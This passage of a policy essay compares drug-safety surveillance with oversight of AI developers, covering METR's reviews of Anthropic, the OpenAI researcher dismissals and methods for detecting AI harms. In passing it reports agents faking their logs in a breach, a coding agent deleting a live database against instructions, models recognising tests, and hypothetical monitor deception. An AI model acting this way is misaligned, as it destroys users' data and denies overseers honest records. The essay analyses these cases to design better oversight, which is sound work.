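After the rofecoxib withdrawal, Graham and several members of Congress wanted a drug safety centre independent of the office that approves drugs. They argued that officials who have approved a drug will be slow to admit they made a mistake. Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd introduced a bill to create such a centre, but it did not pass.

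The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, proposed a compromise in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006). Safety staff would join the review of each new drug and share authority with the approving office over any safety action after approval. Labels on new drugs would also carry a symbol to remind doctors and patients that much about the drugs was still unknown.

The 2007 law that led to Sentinel and the quarterly list of signals also gave the FDA powers it had lacked when dealing with rofecoxib. The agency can now order a company to run a safety study, change a label or restrict how doctors prescribe a drug, and it can fine companies that refuse. The law also sets a timetable of weeks for resolving label disputes. Congress did not create a separate centre for drug safety.

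The FDA can withdraw an approval, but only after offering the company a hearing. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an "imminent hazard". The government has used this power only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Most withdrawals, like rofecoxib's, are formally the company's decision.

The EU went further towards separation. Since 2012 its Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) has reviewed the harms of drugs on sale, with members from every EU country plus independent scientists, a doctors' representative and a patients' representative. PRAC can recommend suspending a drug but can't suspend it. Its recommendation goes to a body that also considers benefit, and in many cases the European Commission makes the final decision.

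EU law also requires every drug company to name one qualified person who is responsible for its safety system. This person must live and work in the EU and be available to regulators at all times. The company still pays their salary, but it can't easily claim that a warning never reached anyone with a duty to act on it.

### Why the decision has to include benefit

An office that looked only at harm would have a reason to withdraw almost any effective drug. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, left the American market in February 2005 after it caused a rare and often fatal brain infection in a few patients. Many other patients wanted it back because nothing else had worked for them. The FDA allowed it back in 2006, with strict monitoring and a requirement that patients know the risk.

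Experts disagreed even about rofecoxib. In February 2005, the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that Merck could put the drug back on sale with stronger warnings, although Merck never did. Ten of the advisers had links to the makers of such drugs, and nine of those ten voted in favour. Without them, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against. The decision needed people who could weigh pain relief against heart attacks and had no financial reason to prefer one answer.

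A hasty restriction also does harm. In 2010, Europe suspended rosiglitazone and the FDA sharply restricted it. Three years later, the FDA lifted most of its restrictions after experts re-examined the main trial.

These cases support giving the final decision to someone who considers both benefits and harms, but not letting that person control the evidence of harm. Safety reviewers can have the right to publish their own analysis and to force a decision by a certain date, even if someone else makes that decision.

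### Whether the reforms made withdrawals faster

There is no good evidence that these reforms shortened the delays before withdrawal. Onakpoya's data end in 2013, six years after the American law and only a year after PRAC began work. Withdrawals are also rare. Downing and colleagues (2017) found three safety withdrawals among 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. A study of delays before and after 2007 would therefore depend on a handful of drugs, and it would miss cases in which a faster label change made a withdrawal unnecessary.

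A separate committee, such as Europe's PRAC, doesn't guarantee speed. In June 2013, PRAC recommended suspending hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that hospitals give to patients who have lost blood, because trials had linked it to kidney damage and deaths in critically ill patients. Later that year it accepted a restriction instead, since the fluid might still help people with sudden heavy bleeding. PRAC recommended suspension again in 2018 because doctors were ignoring the restriction, but the authorities chose more training and tighter supply. The suspension came in 2022, almost nine years after the first recommendation.

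### How AI developers judge their own products

An AI company usually decides what to measure, holds the logs, judges the results and writes the public account. Sidhu and colleagues found that the main regulations and standards give most responsibility for monitoring to the companies that develop or deploy AI. Those companies also depend on outsiders to notice failures. In a study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services.

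*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives three reasons why companies fail at evaluating their own products. Companies want to launch, so they design tests to confirm that a product is ready. Their testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not see how a child or a confused older person would understand an answer. Companies also test at fixed points, although harms such as dependence build up over months. The paper cites a finding that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release.

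Williams and Scurrell conclude that outside oversight is essential, citing aviation, drugs and financial auditing as precedents. The drug precedent supports their conclusion less than they suggest. Merck ran its own trials under an outside regulator's supervision, and the regulator took 18 months to change a label after it had the full count. Outside review helps only if the reviewer can see the evidence and somebody can act on the reviewer's conclusions.

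### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can find faults that a company has missed or preferred to ignore. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times. METR (2026) examined part of the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

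The terms of these reviews have varied. When METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit METR's draft, though METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic could have vetoed their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* altogether but did not remove anything.

In October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like access". The aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up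 its veto but kept the right to redact some information, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

The largest review so far, published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This speed-up is a hazard rather than an injury, because it leaves less time to find dangerous behaviour before the next model arrives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the review for eleven weeks. The reviewers held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

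METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

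Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

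| Review | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Edit it, with METR approving the result |
| Misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it |
| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact anything not already public |
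| Terms announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Redact limited categories, without a veto |

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions may be sincere, because helping rivals move faster could increase the danger. The redactions also protect its commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Drug regulators keep trade secrets too, but an FDA reviewer who reads a company's confidential data works for an agency that can order a label change. METR saw the evidence but had no authority to order Anthropic to do anything. Legislators and the public, who might have pressured the company, did not see it.

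### The August risk report

On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers what Anthropic had said about this acceleration in its August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

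Brinsa, a consultant, compares the two versions of the August report in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, though it considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

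The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given the uncertainty, and Anthropic's public statement may have been correct, but it was wrong to leave out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Anthropic also writes the policy that contains the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy's recent changes. A company that sets and revises a limit, and also judges whether it has reached that limit, needs an outside check even if every step is honest.

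*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who judged from the assessment that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have influenced this decision, but Anthropic made it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would at least put the full evidence before people with legal authority.

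### Whether METR is independent enough

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access and tokens (credit for using their models). METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, 2026). METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months of 2026. Judged by funding alone, METR is more independent than a financial auditor, whose client pays for the audit.

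SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

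METR's two November reports weaken the first objection, because they contradict Anthropic on a sensitive matter shortly before its planned stock market debut. Hiring more staff could resolve the second. Professionalism can't resolve the third, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission has to consider whether a harsh finding will lose it access next time, and readers can't know whether that concern affected a report.

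### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

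The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that his job was to talk to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

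Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the fired researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety committees and advisers. They feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed, and OpenAI has given few details. A company needs to protect secrets, including ones that would help an attacker. OpenAI has also let outsiders test its safeguards. On 22 October, METR published a report on a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. A METR employee and a colleague from another research group found several new weaknesses during the test.

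Even if OpenAI was right, other employees will probably say less to evaluators if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. David Graham kept his job after publicly accusing his own agency of failing to protect patients, partly because American law protects federal employees who do this. AI developers could write down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and let someone outside the company rule on disputes. Lawmakers could also borrow the EU's qualified person role by making a named employee at each developer responsible for the harm records and giving that employee a legal right to speak to regulators.

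### Three kinds of outside reviewer

Governments could give the job to a public agency, to private evaluators they accredit, or to a board that investigates serious incidents. Each has a precedent in other industries.

| | Government body | Accredited evaluator | Investigation board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | FDA; the EU's AI Office | Financial auditors; private firms that certify medical devices in Europe | US National Transportation Safety Board |
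| Who pays | Taxpayers, often with fees from companies | Usually the company under review | Taxpayers |
| What it can see | Anything the law lets it demand, including secrets | What the contract or the accreditation rules cover | Evidence about a particular incident, by subpoena if necessary |
| What it can order | Changes, restrictions or withdrawal | Nothing, but it can refuse a certificate that the company needs | Nothing; it publishes causes and recommendations |
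| Main weakness | Slow, and reluctant to reverse its own decisions | Companies may prefer lenient evaluators | Usually starts after the harm |

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, demand documents, test a general-purpose model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over a released model are stronger than those the FDA had over rofecoxib's label, but the Commission has had them only since August 2026 and still relies heavily on what developers tell it.

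Europe's experience with private certification shows the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own inspectors. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which PIP had chosen and paid, certified its quality controls. PIP also knew when the inspectors were coming. METR avoids the payment problem because donors fund it, but donors may lose interest, so a country can't easily base a permanent system on them. A levy on all large developers would provide steadier funding, but a public office would have to use it to assign evaluators so that developers could not choose their own.

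The transport safety board shows how to separate finding a cause from deciding what to do. Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s so that it could criticize the government's own transport regulators. It can't ground an aircraft model, but the transport secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days. A similar board for AI could carry out the independent investigations that GovAI recommended. After the Hugging Face breach, the board could have compelled OpenAI to hand over its logs, so an outside investigation wouldn't have depended on the company inviting METR.

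These bodies would work best together. Evaluators could run routine checks, the board could investigate serious incidents, and the government agency could decide by a deadline and publish its reasons when it rejects their advice.

The argument for considering benefit before acting is weaker for AI than for drugs in one respect. A patient who loses natalizumab may have no good substitute, but users whose chatbot goes back to last month's version lose only a month of improvements. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. Lawmakers could therefore let safety reviewers order a return to the previous version for two weeks on their own authority, while officials who weigh both harm and benefit decide what to do next. If the previous version has the same fault, the reviewers would need the power to switch off a feature, such as an agent's access to payments. Users would lose more from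 this than from a return to the previous version, so it should require stronger evidence.

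## Matching surveillance methods to kinds of AI harm

Reverting to last month's version of a chatbot helps only if reviewers can tell that this month's version caused the harm. Drug reviewers seldom have to distinguish between versions, because a company usually sells the same tablet for years.

### How AI differs from a drug

Doctors prescribe most drugs for only a few conditions each, so a reviewer can compare a new blood pressure pill with older ones. But people use the same chatbot to write code, check medicine doses and talk about a divorce, so reviewers need a separate harm rate for each risky use.

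A chatbot has no fixed dose either. Reviewers can count hours or messages, but ten minutes discussing a recipe is not the same exposure as ten minutes discussing suicide. The effect also depends on the user. Williams and Scurrell cite a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug, advice that most adults would have ignored. They point out that the same rate of invented facts does more damage when users control money or medical care.

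AI can hurt people who have never used it, such as the colleagues and employer of a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes. That case was also deliberate misuse, which is riskier to publicize than a drug's side effect because a detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards can help criminals.

Finally, agents can do harm through a series of actions that nobody requested. Investigators have one advantage here, because software can record each step.

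### What frequent updates do to a signal

Suppose a harm makes up 1% of reports about AI products in general but 2% of reports about one chatbot. In a year, reviewers receive 3,000 reports about the chatbot, 60 of them about this harm. For a drug, that would be a clear signal. But the developer releases a new version every month, so each of the 12 versions has only 250 reports, with 5 about the harm.

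| Reports that reviewers combine | Reports of the harm | Expected | Reporting odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 versions, equally faulty | 60 | 30 | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.6) |
| One of those versions | 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 (0.8 to 4.9) |
| Three of those versions | 15 | 7.5 | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) |
| All 12 versions, only July's faulty | 38 | 30 | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.7) |
| July's faulty version alone | 10 | 2.5 | 4.1 (2.2 to 7.8) |

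These intervals assume a very large number of reports about other products. If reviewers flag a harm only when the lower end of the interval is above 1, they will flag the chatbot as a whole but none of the versions with 5 reports. Even if all 12 versions were equally faulty, there would be a 57% chance that at least one received nine or more reports, and reviewers might wrongly blame that month's update.

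Pooling the versions solves this problem but can hide a fault in one of them. If the harm makes up 4% of reports about July's version and 1% for the other 11, July's 10 reports of it are enough for a signal on their own, but not when pooled with about 28 from the other versions. Pooling also takes time, and old reports can keep the ratio high for months after the developer fixes a fault.

A sensible compromise is to calculate the ratio for the newest version, for the latest three, and for all versions built on the same underlying model. Reviewers should also consider what each update changed. New instructions about tone might make a chatbot more flattering without affecting its knowledge of medicines, so reviewers could pool the versions when measuring wrong doses but not when measuring flattery. They can make this distinction only if the developer tells them what it changed.

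Medicine has had similar trouble with biologics, whose effects can change when the manufacturing process does. *Biosimilars 101* describes a rise in a rare blood disorder in Europe between 1998 and 2004. Investigators took a long time to link it to a manufacturing change in Eprex, an anaemia drug, even though only three drugs of that type were on the market.

European rules require reports on biologics to give the brand name and batch number, according to *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product*. But *Biosimilars in Oncology* cites a 2020 study in which 76% of reports on these drugs had a traceable brand name and only 5% had a batch number. AI reports have the same gap. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version.

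Flu vaccines are a closer parallel, because manufacturers often change the strains between seasons. EMA's *Interim guidance on enhanced safety surveillance for seasonal influenza vaccines* (2014) set out extra yearly checks to detect any increase in reactions quickly. The agency declared the guidance obsolete in June 2025 because it considered routine surveillance good enough. Australia's TGA still wants companies to confirm before each season that their monitoring could detect such an increase, especially after a change of strain. AI has no routine system of comparable quality, so a short, intensive check after every update would be worthwhile, at least for harms that appear within days.

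### Five kinds of harm and the methods that could show them

| Harm | Pre-release endpoints | Reports | Disproportionality | Log monitoring | Outcome studies | How soon | Likely to be missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute injury to a user | Good for foreseeable cases | Good | Useful for popular products | Shows the bad answer, not the injury | Confirm the cause | Days to months | Injuries that nobody links to the product |
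| Slow harm, such as dependence or lost skill | Poor | Poor | Poor | Shows changes in use | Best method | Months to years | Skills that people never learn |
| Harm to third parties | Partial | Useful if victims can report | Poor, as victims often can't name the product | Partial, and impossible for downloaded models | Useful | Weeks to years | Victims who don't know that AI was involved |
| Improper actions by agents | Partial | Useful | Useful once reports accumulate | Best method | Seldom needed | Minutes to weeks | Actions that the log omits |
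| Rare catastrophe | Essential | Near misses only | No use | Precursors only | Too late | Before the event, or not at all | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |

#### Acute injury to a user

Methods from drug safety suit this harm best because there is usually a known product, an injured person and a date. Before release, developers can also test foreseeable cases, such as questions about medicine doses.

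Even here, reports can arrive slowly. Suppose a chatbot answers a million dosing questions a day and gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100,000, or ten a day. If one in ten of those answers injures someone, there will be one injury a day. At the 6% reporting rate typical for drugs, an office would receive a report about every 17 days and need about 50 days to collect three. By then, the developer may have replaced that version of the chatbot.

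Searching the logs could reveal most of the dangerous answers on the first day, but only if someone had thought to look for them. The reports would show which answers had injured people, and hospital records could later help confirm the cause. All three methods might miss injuries that follow a refusal to answer.

#### Slow harm

People rarely report a skill they have gradually lost, and they can't easily notice one they never learned. Reports and disproportionality analysis are therefore of little use for detecting these harms, and fixed tests before release also miss them. Williams and Scurrell think it plausible that relying on AI early in a career weakens professional judgment, but acknowledge that nobody has documented this systematically.

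An outcome study could detect a loss of skill. A group of employers could randomly give half of their new programmers AI assistance from the first day and the other half after a year, and have everyone take a programming test without AI every few months. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in test scores, they would need about 525 people in each group. The AI developer might release a dozen versions during the study, so the result would apply to working with AI assistance rather than to one model. I don't think this is a serious weakness, since the loss of skill probably depends more on how much work people hand over than on which version they use.

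The researchers would also need to decide which losses count as harm. Someone who has mastered a skill may save time and lose little by handing it over to AI, while a beginner who does the same may never learn it. A good endpoint would be how well people do the tasks they would have to take over if the AI failed.

Logs could provide an earlier warning. For instance, a developer could track whether users check fewer of the AI's answers over time or take longer to end a conversation. These changes wouldn't prove harm, but they could help researchers decide whom to study.

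#### Harm to third parties

Someone who loses money to a phone scam that uses a cloned voice probably can't say which program produced the voice, so requiring a product name on the report form would exclude many victims. An office needs reports from banks, police forces and schools as well as from individuals. It could measure trends by adding questions about AI to regular surveys of crime victims, which also cover people who never report a crime.

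Developers' logs may show who asked for a fake image, but seldom whom it hurt, and they don't cover downloaded models.

Some victims don't know that AI was involved. Williams and Scurrell mention an insurer that allegedly used predictive software to deny care to older patients after they left hospital. A patient would see only the refusal. To find wrongful refusals, an auditor would have to take a random sample of the insurer's decisions and ask independent doctors to judge the same cases.

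#### Improper actions by agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 records, a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

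Developers may not be testing for such failures. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a security benchmark for agents, involved an attacker. An agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database when no one is attacking it.

The registry can't show how often agents fail because it doesn't include the number of tasks they completed. Among generative systems that had acted themselves, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those on assistants. Far more of the records on autonomous systems came from real failures, while many of those on assistants described researchers' demonstrations, so the percentages don't show that autonomous systems are seven times as dangerous.

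Logs are the best method for this harm because software could detect a deleted database within minutes. However, Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be spread across several companies. The developer might see the command to delete the database, but only the customer knows that the agent was not supposed to touch it. The log also needs to be kept where the agent can't alter it, since the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of theirs.

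#### Rare catastrophe

Surveillance relies on data about harm that has already happened, so it can't be the main protection against an event that might kill thousands of people. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also very weak evidence of safety. Ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 26% a year. Ruling out a risk above 1% a year would take about 300 years. Both figures assume a constant risk, which is unlikely while models are becoming more capable.

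Prevention therefore has to depend on tests before release and on precursors, the smaller failures that might come before a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends using simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as evidence of observed harm. For example, a developer could decide which result would stop a release, then test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Some models can recognize when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from pre-release tests.

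Precursors include an agent escaping from its sandbox and a thief getting partway to a model's weights. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that organizations make near misses easy to report, protect the people who report them and use what they learn to improve their tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses countries' AI governance, has a separate criterion for reporting near misses and precursors.

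Even good records of precursors leave a lot of uncertainty about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if three safeguards fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. If a single cause can disable all of them, such as a model that has learned to deceive its monitors, they could fail together close to once in 100 attempts. Investigators need to know how often safeguards fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

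### Near misses and crash investigations in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

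NASA's voluntary reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began in April 1976 to fill this gap. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, pays for it. The scheme has received more than 2.3 million reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. Staff then remove the reporter's identity and destroy the original report.

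Reporting protects a pilot from fines and licence suspensions only if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident, the pilot has had no other violation in five years, and the report reaches NASA within ten days.

This model suits agents and the precursors of catastrophe better than the drug model, which usually has nothing to record until someone is hurt. Under this model, an engineer could report that an agent had almost sent customers' passwords to a stranger, and other companies could check their own agents the same week.

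The aviation scheme's incentive to report would be harder to copy. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, which AI engineers don't have. Engineers would instead need protection from dismissal, a real concern after OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The scheme also provides no measure of how often problems occur and no power to order anyone to fix them.

Crash investigators can learn a lot from one event, while drug reviewers usually need many cases. The crash investigators' method would suit a serious incident involving an AI agent, because they could reconstruct the agent's actions step by step. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that specialist teams compile aviation's records, while AI incident databases have no comparable investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends giving investigators access to the system, its documentation and its logs.

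*Beyond Training* (2026) warns that companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them unless companies, regulators and investigators are separate. An investigation needs a crash or near miss to study, so it can't replace tests before release.

### Disclosure of software vulnerabilities

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing the details. One report can be enough, even before anyone has been hurt, because the company's engineers can reproduce the problem themselves.

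This suits deliberate misuse better than the drug safety approach does, including misuse that harms third parties or could lead to a catastrophe. For example, if a researcher finds a prompt that makes an AI model explain how to produce a nerve agent, it would be absurd to wait for three cases before acting and reckless to publish the prompt immediately.

A flaw in one model may also affect others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres send each report to everyone who needs it, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so researchers often have to fill in several different forms. Longpre's team built FLARE-AI, which replaces these with one form that has six required fields and can send the report to many organizations at once.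 People can report a flaw that has not caused harm, and the form asks early on whether a malicious person could exploit it. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

Many companies are not ready to receive such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Policies usually covered conventional security failures (91%), but seldom covered jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards (27%), or hallucination, when a model invents facts (17%). A company's security team might therefore not accept a teacher's report that the company's chatbot gave pupils dangerous advice.

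Fixing an AI flaw can be harder than fixing ordinary software. A developer might block one dangerous prompt without stopping a reworded version, and it can't force people to update a model they have downloaded. Longpre and colleagues also recognize that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

### Surveillance of infectious diseases

A successful deepfake scam can lead to more scams because other criminals copy it, whereas one patient's liver failure doesn't make the next patient's more likely. If such scams doubled every month, 10 cases in January would become 640 by July. An office would need to notice the growth early, even if it couldn't calculate an exact rate.

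The six epidemic phases that Abraham and colleagues used for self-driving cars can help match surveillance methods to AI harms. The phases range from no known cases to rare cases under effective control, and each calls for a different response, such as closer monitoring at first and mandatory reporting or audits later.

The researchers also applied a simplified version to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Raw counts surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, the researchers dated the increase in risk to March 2022. The risk then stayed high for 43 months. They used the whole series to find that date, so the result doesn't prove that anyone could have detected the increase in 2022.

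The labels also depend on the researchers' choices. They classified the latest period as "endemic unmitigated" under their simplified scheme, but as "endemic mitigated" under the full six-phase scheme. They preferred the more pessimistic label because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the underlying risk. They found a drop in risk after TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in August 2020, but no improvement after later national and international measures. There were very few incidents in 2020, so I would not put much weight on the TikTok result.

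The infectious-disease model still best fits third-party harms that spread by imitation, such as fraud and fake sexual images. Public health offices often use sentinel sites, selected clinics that report at regular intervals even when they have no cases. An AI office could ask a sample of banks and schools to do the same each month. It would then know how many institutions were looking for these harms, and a rise in cases would be less likely to reflect a burst of news coverage.
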